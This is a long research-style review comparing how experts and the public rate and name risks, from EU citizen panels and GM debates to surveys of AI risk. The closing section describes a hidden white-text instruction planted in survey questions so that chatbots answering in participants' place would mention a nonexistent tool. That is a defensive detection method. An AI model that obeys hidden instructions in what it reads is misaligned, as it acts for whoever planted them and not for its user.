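Comparing the CIMULACT topics took people nearly eight months of work. Rosa, Gudowsky and Repo (2021), in *Sensemaking and lens-shaping*, tested whether software could do something similar in less than one month. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The software treats each group as a topic and estimates what share of each document belongs to it. It doesn't take the words' meanings into account, so the researchers have to name the topics themselves.

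The analysis covered 16 reports, including one from CIMULACT, and used 20 topics, a number chosen after trying several between 12 and 50. The differences were clearest in eight of the topics.

| Modelled topic | Share of CIMULACT report | Average share of expert reports |
|---|---|---|
| Food and energy systems transformation | 47.7% | 8.3% |
| Public services using data | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Multi-level EU development | 6.2% | 1.4% |
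| Challenge-driven research | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Global economic change | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| National intelligence for governance | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Developing new materials | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| National economic growth | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The citizens' report gave much less space to economic growth and new materials than the expert reports did, and much more to food, energy and public services. Some of the smaller gaps are less reliable than they look, because the expert averages for four topics each exclude one report that covered that topic heavily. One excluded report, on Europe's regions, devoted 62.2% of its text to multi-level EU development. Including it would raise the experts' average from 1.4% to about 5%, close to CIMULACT's 6.2%. The gap in challenge-driven research also nearly disappears when the report excluded from that average is counted.

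Even the largest gap may partly reflect writing style. The words that define "food and energy systems transformation" include "food" and "energy", but also "research", "system", "models", "development" and "process". The CIMULACT partners wrote every topic as a call for research funding, with a challenge, a scope and an expected impact, and such calls are full of general words like these.

Five of the 20 topics hardly appeared in the citizens' report. Rosa and colleagues single out three that many of the other reports discussed: the economics of demographic change (11 of the 16), the EU's place in the world (9), and technologies for producing and distributing energy (10). Citizens did discuss age, however, as the human readers had scored a topic called "Deconstruction of age". The software's result seems to mean that citizens discussed ageing in different words from economists.

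To check whether the two methods agreed, the researchers took the 16 citizen topics that human readers had judged closest to the expert reports or most widely covered by them. They matched 13 of these to the four modelled topics that CIMULACT had emphasised most. They considered this good agreement, and it suggests that the software identified the same broad themes as the readers. It doesn't support the claim that citizens had found new subjects, because the themes on which citizens wrote far more than experts were also the ones on which the two groups agreed most.

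The method would probably miss a new risk anyway. Rosa and colleagues say it may not be suitable for finding weak signals (early signs of change), because these often come from niches that disappear when the software searches for common patterns. A warning from one citizen in one vision would have disappeared too.

### How much came from the citizens?

Many of the people who judged the citizens' contribution had an interest in the result. The researchers who compared the topics had helped design and run CIMULACT, and they acknowledged that this might affect their objectivity. Fraunhofer ISI, the German research institute that guided the comparison, was a partner in the project. Readers can use the researchers' published scores to check the arithmetic, but not the judgment behind each score, such as giving a passage a 1 rather than a 2.

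It is also unclear whose ideas they were scoring. The phrase "screen addiction" comes from a finished topic, produced after experts had drawn needs from the visions and officials had helped to edit the result. Someone would have to trace it back to the original 179 visions to learn whether a citizen had raised it. The visions were not entirely spontaneous either. In three EU projects that used the same method, including CIMULACT, their subjects tended to follow each project's theme and the magazine its organisers had sent participants.

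The organisers asked for visions of a desirable future, not for dangers, so participants could express a worry only indirectly, as something that a good future would not contain. A participant who expected a new medical device to fail in a particular way had no obvious place to say so.

The Commission's use of the results also suggests that citizens mostly confirmed its existing priorities. Hebáková, Ratinger and colleagues (2018), in *Report on the impact of the project*, found that 15 of the final 23 topics overlapped with the EU's research programme for 2018–2020. They note that an overlap doesn't show whether CIMULACT contributed anything new. In interviews, officials said the project had affected the programme and in some cases had led to a specific call for research. They said it had also helped them justify parts of the programme and given them confidence that the programme matched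 what citizens wanted.

### Forums about risk itself

CIMULACT shows that citizens and experts had different priorities, but it gives no example that clearly passes the three-part test for a missed risk. Public exercises on a specific hazard are more likely to produce such an example, because the organisers ask citizens about that hazard directly.

In November 2014, a network called ECAST (Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology) held day-long forums for NASA in Phoenix and Boston. Nearly 200 people read background material and discussed, in small groups with a facilitator, how to detect asteroids, how to protect the Earth from them, and a planned mission to bring asteroid material into orbit around the Moon. NASA was considering two designs for the mission, one to capture a whole small asteroid and the other to lift a boulder from a larger one. Many participants liked the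 boulder design because it would give NASA practice at deflecting asteroids. NASA's engineers had already identified that advantage, and a committee of the US National Research Council had described the main methods of protecting the Earth, from evacuation to nuclear explosions, in 2010. NASA learned from the forums which considerations mattered to people and why, but the participants don't appear to have identified a hazard that the experts had missed.

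A British jury on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, produced more specific advice on safety. In 2005, NanoJury UK brought together about 20 residents of Halifax, in West Yorkshire, for evening meetings with expert witnesses. Its backers included a nanoscience centre at Cambridge University, Greenpeace and the *Guardian* newspaper. The jurors wanted manufacturers to test nanoparticles as if they were new substances, even when the same material was known to be safe in larger pieces, and to put plain-English labels on products that contained them. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had already made very similar recommendations in a joint report in 2004, and the jurors may simply have learned of them from the witnesses. The jurors also raised a point about fairness, asking that any medical benefits be available to everyone through the National Health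 Service.

The British government's debate on genetically modified crops, *GM Nation?*, gave the public more freedom to choose the subject. It began with nine workshops on what the debate should cover. In the summer of 2003, its organisers held or supported more than 600 public meetings and collected about 37,000 questionnaires. Because people with strong opinions were most likely to attend, the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. They met in ten groups, spent two weeks learning more about it, and then met again.

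According to the debate's final report, the public was uneasy about GM crops and, as people learned more, they became increasingly convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term health effects. A panel of scientists that reviewed the evidence for the government in the same year considered the health risk from the GM foods then on sale to be very low, but also acknowledged gaps in knowledge about long-term effects. The scientists and the public therefore recognized the same uncertainty but disagreed about how much caution it called for.

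Participants also asked questions that the scientific review did not try to answer. They wanted to know whether companies would put profit before safety, whether they could trust the government to regulate those companies, and who would pay if GM crops contaminated a neighbour's field. These questions matter for safety because a crop that is harmless under the right controls may cause damage if nobody enforces those controls. Scientists who assess only the crop can easily leave out this risk, but other experts had not. The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, the advisory body that had proposed the debate, included specialists in ethics and farming as well as scientists, and it was already studying how to compensate farmers for contamination.

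## Do experts and the public rate AI risks differently?

Closed rating makes it easy to compare the public with experts because both groups can score the same list of risks. It can point to underrated risks, but it can't identify risks missing from the list or reveal disagreements about them. If loneliness isn't on the list, for example, the ratings can't show whether the public worries about it more than experts do.

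### Dread, unfamiliarity and death counts

The best-known comparison of expert and public risk ratings predates surveys about AI. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had four groups of Americans judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while 15 professional risk assessors ranked it 20th.

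The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, while the lay ratings followed it much less closely. Mistakes about the number of deaths don't fully explain this difference. The League members and the students expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, but they rated it riskiest because they were thinking about an exceptional year. In later work, Slovic and colleagues traced lay ratings to two groups of qualities, an explanation known as the psychometric account of risk perception. The more important group was dread, which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other was unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects.

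In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk: Myth or Reality?* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. The 15 experts in the 1979 study came from fields as varied as law, geography and economics, and none could have specialized in all 30 hazards. Later studies recruited people who knew the hazard in question, but those people also differed from the public in sex, education and income. Men tend to rate risks lower than women do, so a mostly male group of experts may give lower ratings for reasons unrelated to expertise.

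The psychometric account is also harder to apply to AI. The experts in 1979 could use death statistics, but no such figures exist for most AI risks, so experts have to rely on argument and analogy like everyone else.

### American voters and machine-learning researchers

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 396 registered US voters with 118 researchers who had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023, both groups rated 18 scenarios ranging from biased hiring tools to human extinction. They estimated the probability that each scenario would happen within "a decade or two", then rated its impact from negligible to catastrophic.

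Overall, the voters considered the scenarios both more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and the gap was about twice as large for damage as for likelihood. But the two groups ordered the scenarios similarly. Both thought that extinction, the collapse of civilisation and rule by AI were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, and much worse if they happened.

The shared order had two exceptions. Relative to the other risks, voters gave more weight than researchers did to misuse, such as terrorists building biological weapons with AI. Voters also thought the existential scenarios were more likely than researchers did.

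Gruetzemacher and colleagues also checked whether people who gave one scenario a high score tended to give another a high score. In both groups, for example, people who expected a terrorist attack with biological or chemical weapons to be very damaging tended to expect the same of an attack with AI weapons (the correlation was 0.66 among researchers and 0.71 among voters). But more of the likelihood ratings were correlated among voters. Voters who expected misuse also tended to expect geopolitical conflict, and those who expected conflict tended to expect catastrophe. These ratings were less closely linked among researchers.

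Voters may have had a chain of events in mind, with an attack leading to a war and the war to collapse. Some voters may also have just dragged every slider to the right, which would make their answers correlate too. Simple correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

The expert sample also has a weakness. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers and about 1.5% finished the survey, so those who did may have been more or less worried about AI than most researchers. They were also young (32 on average) and 84% male.

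### Seventy-one statements in Germany

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from a longer list of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The researchers surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each participant rated a random 15 of the statements for likelihood, risk to themselves, usefulness and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

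On average, the public rated the developments as riskier than the experts did (35 against 19) and less useful (−5 against 15). But the experts thought them more likely than the public did (25 against 13), the reverse of the American result. Much of this reversal is because the German list includes welcome developments, such as better health, that experts confidently expected. On individual statements, the public's ratings were sometimes higher than the experts' and sometimes lower.

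| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 | 18 | 40 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
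| decides on medical treatments | 47 | 30 | 13 | 46 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −6 | −29 | 40 | 65 |

Of the 71 statements, criminal misuse ranks highest for risk among both the public and the experts. The two top tens share four other statements, about AI supervising our private lives, knowing everything about us, determining warfare and controlling which messages we receive. The rest of the public's top ten is about AI taking decisions away from people: judging legal cases, making political decisions, hiring and firing, making independent decisions that affect our lives, and escaping human control. The experts' other five include AI writing the news, dividing society and favouring certain groups.

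The experts' ranking is only approximate, because each person saw 15 of the 71 statements and so only about 25 experts rated each one. Judging from the published spread of answers, a gap of less than about 25 points between experts and the public could easily be due to chance for a typical statement. The gaps on medical treatment and on the likelihood of loneliness, bias and extinction are well above that, but the gap on the risk of criminal misuse is not.

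The word "risk" also makes the scores hard to compare. The public gave AI that destroys humanity a risk score of 42, below the 61 for AI that knows everything about them. That makes sense only if people lowered the score for things they thought unlikely, or if some of them didn't take the question seriously. The public's scores are also generally closer to the middle of the scale, so experts can look more worried than the public about the highest-rated risks just because they use more of the scale.

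Experts and the public also weighed risk and benefit differently. Brauner and colleagues estimated that perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk in experts' overall view of AI, but only about twice as much in the public's. Members of the public who saw AI as riskier also tended to see it as less useful, and this link was much weaker among experts (a correlation of −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for experts). Earlier research had found the same link for other technologies. One explanation is that people judge both risk and benefit from a general feeling about a technology.

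Brauner and colleagues say their study applies the psychometric model, but they didn't ask how dreadful or unfamiliar each development seemed, so their results don't test Slovic's explanation. His explanation fits the public's higher expectation of extinction fairly well, but it fits loneliness less well because loneliness is neither new nor catastrophic.

### Seven concerns in the United States

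The largest comparison is a pair of surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts. Pew found the experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Both groups answered between August and October 2024. The table shows the share of each group who were "extremely" or "very" concerned about each of seven problems.

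| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI being used to impersonate people | 78% | about two-thirds |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | about 60% |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | about half or more |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

Bias shows why levels of concern and rankings should be compared separately. The same share of each group was highly concerned about bias, but it ranked last among the public's seven concerns and around the middle of the experts', because the public was more worried than experts about nearly everything else.

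The widest gap, at 31 points, is on jobs. The public was also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years (64%, against 39% of experts). But experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62%, against 33% of the public). About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

McClain and colleagues also published results by sex, which makes it possible to check part of Rowe and Wright's objection. Among the experts, 24% of women and 11% of men were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 55% of women and 46% of men in the general public. Even the female experts were much less concerned than men in the general public, so a shortage of women among the experts can't explain most of the gap. Income, education and the benefits that people who work on AI get from it might explain some of the gap. Among the experts,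 76% expected AI to do them more good than harm, against 24% of the public.

The experts also disagreed among themselves. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The public's figure was 59%, close to the academics'.

### What 272 risk specialists concluded

The experts in these three comparisons worked on AI, but not necessarily on its dangers. The June 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists in AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. This lets them learn from one another without deferring to the most senior person.

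The 272 experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all of them. They assessed the 24 risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, each rating only those they had relevant knowledge of. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

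Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives the expected severity. An expert who assigned 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% to the five levels would produce

(1 × 0.10) + (2 × 0.20) + (3 × 0.30) + (4 × 0.25) + (5 × 0.15) = 3.15.

These were the five highest averages if governments and companies added no new safeguards.

| Risk | Expected severity | Probability of catastrophe |
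|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI "races") | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The differences in severity are tiny, so the order within the top five means little. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts estimated that five would still exceed 10%, including environmental harm and a category that combines inequality with unemployment.

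Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked near the bottom, in 20th place. The welfare of AI systems also received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main results because their definitions of harm covered only people, institutions and the environment. They warn against reading its low ratings as a judgment that the subject is unimportant.

The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, this time from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. Overreliance rose to eighth, 12 places higher than when the same panel rated severity. A gap that large between experts and the public would look like a serious disagreement.

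The severity scale may have contributed to overreliance's low ranking. It defined harm in ten areas, such as physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but none covered loneliness or the loss of skills. An expert who expected chatbots to weaken friendships had no obvious severity level to assign.

The panel came from 37 countries but was fairly narrow. Of those who gave the relevant details, 79% were in North America or Europe, 68% were men, and more than two-thirds worked at universities or other research organisations. Only nine worked at a leading AI company and 12 in government. The number of experts per category ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the transparency of AI systems. Some experts nominated themselves, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects. Saeri and colleagues add that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes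 much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Machine-learning researchers may therefore be calmer than the public, while risk specialists may not be.

### Setting the Delphi results beside the public's

Nobody has asked a sample of the public the Delphi questions. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US group that studies prediction, has asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions, but mostly about how quickly AI will advance and spread, not about which risks matter most. Pew's seven concerns are the easiest public ranking to match with the Delphi categories, although Pew asked about them a year earlier.

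| Public's concerns, in order | Closest Delphi category | Experts' placing |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Fraud and scams | Outside the top five |
| Misuse of personal information | Loss of privacy | Outside the top five |
| Inaccurate information | False or misleading information | 5th by severity |
| Not understanding what AI can do | No close match | None |
| Less connection between people | Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th by severity, 8th by concern |
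| Job loss | Inequality and unemployment | Outside the top five, but an 11% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards |
| Bias | Unfair discrimination | Outside the top five |

The public and the Delphi panel both took inaccurate information seriously. They differed more clearly over fraud and privacy, which topped the public's list but were not in the panel's top five. This is partly because the Delphi scale gives high scores only to risks that could cause enormous harm. Scams that take $5,000 from each of many people would worry the public but wouldn't seem catastrophic to anyone.

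Lost connection only loosely matches the Delphi category, which mentions weaker social ties but also covers trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency. The panel may have been thinking mainly of such accidents.

The other four risks in the Delphi top five have no counterpart on Pew's list, so Pew's respondents could not have ranked them, however worried they were. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about weapons and cyberattacks, voters gave those risks more weight than researchers did.

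### Where the public's ratings differ consistently

Across the three direct comparisons, very few risks show the same gap each time.

| Risk | US voters, 2023 | German public | US adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Higher than experts | Higher | Not among the seven concerns |
| Loneliness or lost connection | Not asked | Higher | Higher |
| Job loss | No separate result | Similar risk, slightly lower likelihood | Much higher |
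| Malicious use | Higher | Slightly lower | Higher for impersonation |
| Bias | No separate result | Lower | Same level, lower in order |

The public is consistently more likely than AI researchers to expect AI to escape control or destroy humanity. It is also more concerned about loneliness and lost connection, although this gap depends on the wording of the question. The Germans and the experts rated the statement that AI will reduce our need for relationships very similarly, and differed only when the statement mentioned loneliness. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), which surveyed only the public, about half of 5,023 adults expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, which suggests that the concern has lasted.

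Bias is the only risk that the public consistently gives lower priority than experts do. This fits the argument that people rarely see enough of a system's decisions to notice that it is biased. On jobs, often treated as the typical public worry, experts and the public differed widely in the United States but hardly at all in Germany.

Of these, lost connection is the best candidate for a risk that experts underrate, because the public ranked it higher in two countries and the main expert study barely measured it. But the ratings can't show whether AI is making people lonelier, or settle the disagreement about extinction. To explain the gaps they found, Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered whether researchers might play down dangers that their own work helps to create, or voters might overreact to frightening subjects such as terrorism, but they concluded that their data could not distinguish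 between the two explanations.

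## What harms do lay people name in their own words?

Since 2022, several surveys have used open-ended questions to find out which AI harms people think of on their own. Participants answered alone, usually online, with no discussion or witnesses to question. Their answers therefore show roughly which concerns people would bring to an assembly before deliberating, and provide a baseline for judging what deliberation adds. If one person in four names a danger in a seven-minute survey, an assembly naming the same danger after four days doesn't show that deliberation finds hidden risks.

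### Twenty-four situations with a chatbot

The most detailed of these surveys is *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers questioned 960 people in the United States in August and September 2025. They worked from an expert taxonomy of the failure modes of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). For each of 12 failure modes, they wrote two short scenarios, most of them about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, you ask Waso for nut-free recipes because you are cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and it suggests a recipe that uses a cereal containing nuts.

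Eight experts in responsible AI checked the scenarios: five PhD students, two master's students and an assistant professor. For each scenario, four of them judged whether it illustrated the intended failure mode. At least three of the four agreed on 21 of the 24 scenarios, and the researchers moved two of the others to a different failure mode. The experts didn't list any risks of their own, so the study has no expert answers to compare with the public's.

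Half of the participants read only the situation, such as the request for nut-free recipes, and wrote about something that could go wrong and what consequences it might have. The other half also read what had gone wrong and wrote only about the consequences. About 20 people saw each version of each scenario.

In the half that had to imagine the failure, 27.8% described poor or unsatisfactory output, such as a dull or long-winded answer, and 26.7% described hallucination, where a chatbot presents false information as fact. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data, although both are common in public reports of AI incidents. They also rarely mentioned developers' failure to explain what a model can't do.

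Li and colleagues think that people notice the failures they meet themselves, which is close to what the argument from local knowledge predicts. Chatbot users will eventually catch a chatbot making something up, but they can't tell from an answer whose writing the developer trained it on. Only 63 participants didn't use generative AI. They brought up data collection more often than the others, and one said that the technology was "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". Of the full sample, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey published that year, so a more typical sample might have said more about data collection.

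Participants' silence about malicious use is probably misleading. Most scenarios asked them to imagine themselves using Waso, which, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, may have discouraged them from thinking of the user as a source of harm. Americans clearly know that criminals use AI, since impersonation was the public's top concern in Pew's comparison with experts, but they don't seem to think of it when imagining everyday tasks such as planning dinner. Malicious use is also the largest gap in developers' own accounts, and asking people what could go wrong with a tool may not fill it.

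### Over-reliance and punishment for using AI

Li and colleagues sorted the answers with existing taxonomies of failure modes and harms, but some answers didn't fit. They made the following changes.

| New category | What it covers | What the taxonomy had before |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Trusting AI too much and no longer thinking critically | "Improper use", mainly professionals who don't check AI's work |
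| Poor output and parroting | Disappointing answers, and answers copied from a source | One category for failing to meet users' expectations |
| Erroneous prompting | Users who ask for a reasonable thing in the wrong way | Nothing |
| Academic and workplace repercussions | Punishment for using AI where a school or employer doesn't allow it | Nothing |
| Productivity loss | Time that users waste on bad output | Nothing |
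| Legal consequences | Any legal trouble that follows from using AI | "Erosion of due process" |

Experts had clearly already identified at least one of these risks, over-reliance. Li and colleagues took their definition of it from the 2024 taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues. Li and colleagues already had it in their list of harms and added it only to the list of failure modes. The MIT repository also has a category for it. Experts may still underrate it, since the Delphi panel ranked it low in severity, but this survey didn't measure how serious it is.

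Punishment for using AI is a better candidate for a harm that experts missed. None of the repository's 24 subdomains is about schools or employers punishing people who use AI, although an individual entry might mention it. However, the taxonomy of failure modes already included "contested use", which can lead to false accusations of dishonesty, and other researchers had written about "perceptual harms", which people suffer when others suspect them of using AI. The participants added the punishment of people who really did use it.

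The scenarios also made this answer likely. About a third of them took place in schools or colleges, and several mentioned an assignment. When participants imagined a student using Waso to summarise articles for homework, 15 of about 20 named academic repercussions. The researchers considered these repercussions a likely result of several scenarios. So the concern came partly from the people who wrote the questions, which is a problem under the first condition of the three-part test.

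Failing a course for breaking a rule about chatbots may not be a risk of AI at all, since the harm comes from the rule, which the school may be right to enforce. But a student deciding whether to use a chatbot would want to know about it. Wasted time is far less serious than biological weapons, but it matters to someone with a deadline. These additions seem to fill gaps in a particular taxonomy rather than identify dangers nobody had noticed. They show that a list compiled from incident reports can omit problems too small or too private for anyone to report.

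### What people fear from an AI they have imagined

An earlier survey gave participants more freedom. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans to imagine "Tech-X", which resembled the chatbots of the time, and "Tech-X 10", a much more capable successor five to ten years in the future. Participants listed tasks for each and chose the one they thought AI would change most. Medicine, education and research were popular choices.

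Each participant then answered questions about that task:

1. How would it benefit people?
2. What harm could come from misuse or unintended effects?
3. What harm could follow if the AI did the task badly?
4. What would be the harms and benefits of never developing it?
5. Should anyone develop it?

Participants also said who would feel each benefit or harm most and how large it would be. The table gives the share of participants who named each kind of harm, leaving out vague answers. The columns add up to more than 100% because one answer could include several harms.

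| Kind of harm | From misuse or unintended effects | From poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Social and psychological | 35.3% | 26.4% |
| Economic | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| Safety and security | 21.7% | 7.8% |
| Physical | 16.9% | 29.8% |
| Poor quality and distrust of AI | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Obstacles to learning and personal development | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| Distrust of institutions, legal problems and similar | 12.2% | 9.2% |
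| Slower progress | 2.0% | 4.7% |

The most common social and psychological harms from misuse were manipulation (12.9%), misinformation (12.5%) and harm to mental health (12.2%). Seventeen people (about 6%) mentioned extinction unprompted. Participants said much more about misuse here than in the Carnegie Mellon survey, probably because one question asked about it.

These percentages are approximate. Three researchers read about a quarter of the answers and drew up categories, which GPT-4 then applied to the rest. Its labels agreed reasonably well with theirs on the two questions about harm, but it could easily have put an unusual worry in a category that didn't quite fit. Mun and colleagues published all the answers, so others can redo the sorting.

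### Did they go beyond the experts' lists?

Mun and colleagues compared these harms with a list that Irene Solaiman and other AI researchers published in 2023. They considered distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress to be additions to the list or more detailed versions of harms already on it. They made the comparison while discussing their results and did not match each answer to the list, so it is much less thorough than the CIMULACT comparison.

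The list already had a heading for "trustworthiness and autonomy" (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, *Anticipating Impacts*, 2023), so distrust was not really new, but participants specified who would lose trust in whom. One person wrote that bad medical AI would lower trust in medical professionals. That detail is useful to a hospital because patients may blame the doctor for the software's mistake.

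Stalled progress is a stronger candidate for a harm missing from the list, but very few people raised it. Participants gave it the highest average severity of any harm from misuse, though that average came from only about six people. It was also a natural answer given the exercise, because someone who has just chosen medical research as the task AI will change most is quite likely to say that bad AI would hold back medical research.

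When asked about never developing the technology, participants named a broader kind of harm, the losses from doing without AI. About a third said that this would limit human potential, mainly through wasted time and inefficiency, and about a quarter mentioned lost access to information or help. One pointed out that immigrants would find it harder to get translations. Taxonomies of AI risk usually leave out such losses because they list ways in which AI causes harm. But the size of these losses predicted participants' decisions better than the size of the harms from AI, and 83% thought that someone should develop their chosen application. A government that wants to know what the public would accept should probably ask about both. Economists routinely count the losses from not using a technology, though, so experts had hardly overlooked this danger.

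Experts had listed harms that participants seldom mentioned, including AI's environmental damage and the treatment of "data labour", the people who label and sort the material that AI systems learn from. Only four or five of the 295 participants named environmental harm in answer to either question about the dangers of AI.

By 2025 this seemed to have changed. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, 11.6% of participants named environmental harm when they explained their opinion of generative AI's impact. Li and colleagues noted that earlier studies had not found it to be a major public concern, and suggested that people had learned about it from the news. Awareness may well have grown along with public concern about data centres. But the researchers had already raised the subject in the preceding question, which asked for participants' opinion of AI's impact "on you, people around you, society, and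 the environment". *Particip-AI* had not mentioned the environment to its participants. Either way, experts had listed this risk before most of the public was talking about it.

### Does asking more people help?

According to the argument from numbers, a larger group will name more risks even if its members never speak to each other. Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, provide some evidence for this. They gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, descriptions of 745 algorithms found in US government documents, from tools that predict Medicare fraud to scores for hazardous waste sites. Up to five workers read about each algorithm, rated its potential to harm society and explained their rating. After removing poor answers, the researchers sorted the remaining 2,560 explanations into 21 topics with the help of software.

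On average, one reader raised 3 topics, two together raised 5, three raised 6.5, four raised 7.8 and five raised 8.7, so each extra reader added fewer new topics than the one before. Many of the topics weren't risks. Some were only that the reader thought the tool was good, or that it had to do with the environment. Three topics were about problems with the algorithm itself (privacy, bias and harmful results), and each extra reader added only about 0.3 of these. Barnett and Diakopoulos say they can't tell how much of the variety comes from diversity of thought and how much from a larger volume of text.

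They compared their findings with six ethical concerns about algorithms that Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues had drawn from academic research in 2016.

| Concern | Meaning | Did the crowd raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misguided evidence | The algorithm learns from biased or poor data | Yes |
| Inconclusive evidence | It treats an uncertain pattern as a firm conclusion | Partly |
| Unfair outcomes | Its decisions treat some people worse than others | Partly |
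| Inscrutable evidence | Nobody can follow how it reached a decision | No |
| Transformative effects | It changes how people understand and organise society | No |
| Traceability | It is hard to say who is responsible for harm | No |

The crowd's most common concern about the algorithms was privacy, which appeared in about a quarter of the explanations. Mittelstadt and colleagues had discussed privacy under transformative effects, so the crowd arguably identified part of that category too. It had little chance of identifying some of the other categories, because crowd members saw only a short description of each tool, which would rarely reveal whether anyone could explain its decisions, and nobody asked them who should be responsible.

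The crowd added no general concern to the academic list, but some readers described specific ways a tool could fail. Readers pointed out that a tool for choosing which factories to inspect could lead to unnecessary closures, and that workers could then lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health might suffer. Another tool predicted which areas had a high risk of fire, and a reader worried that firefighters would neglect the areas it missed. An expert could have worked out either problem, though a designer thinking only about accuracy might have overlooked them.

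### Do different people name different harms?

Kieslich and colleagues gave three groups the same task, so their study comes closest of these to a direct comparison between lay people and specialists. In summer 2023, they asked European news consumers, content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and technology developers to write short stories, set five years in the future, about how generative AI could damage the news environment. After removing unsuitable ones, they analysed 119 stories: 35 from consumers, 41 from creators and 43 from developers.

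The three groups agreed on most of the main dangers, including fake news, job losses, political polarisation and a decline in the quality of journalism. They differed most clearly on harms to personal well-being, which were common in consumers' stories but rare in those by creators and developers. Consumers' characters became addicted or depressed or, in a few cases, killed themselves, often after online harassment. Hacking and other security problems appeared rarely, mainly in developers' stories.

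The instructions could have produced this result, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that lay people notice personal harms that specialists overlook. Consumers had to make a news consumer the main character, and developers had to write about a developer. A story about an ordinary reader will naturally dwell on what happens to that reader. The researchers added this rule because people in a trial run had trouble imagining unfamiliar characters. The study would have been more informative if some participants in each group had written about a character from the other group.

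All the writers also read background material that described accuracy, attribution and bias as limitations of generative AI. These three problems then appeared in the stories as threats to the quality of news. The "developers" worked in information technology, and few were likely to be specialists in AI risk. The study therefore compares people with different jobs more than it compares the public with the experts who write taxonomies.

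### Could a language model do the same job?

Some participants in these surveys may have had a chatbot answer for them. Kieslich and colleagues removed 17 stories because of signs such as suspiciously fast writing or a structure typical of ChatGPT. Li and colleagues added an instruction to each open question, in tiny white text that people couldn't see, to mention "Nexis", an AI tool that didn't exist. A chatbot would read the instruction if somebody pasted the question in. Neither method catches everyone, so some of the harms reported in surveys of this kind may come from language models instead of lay people.

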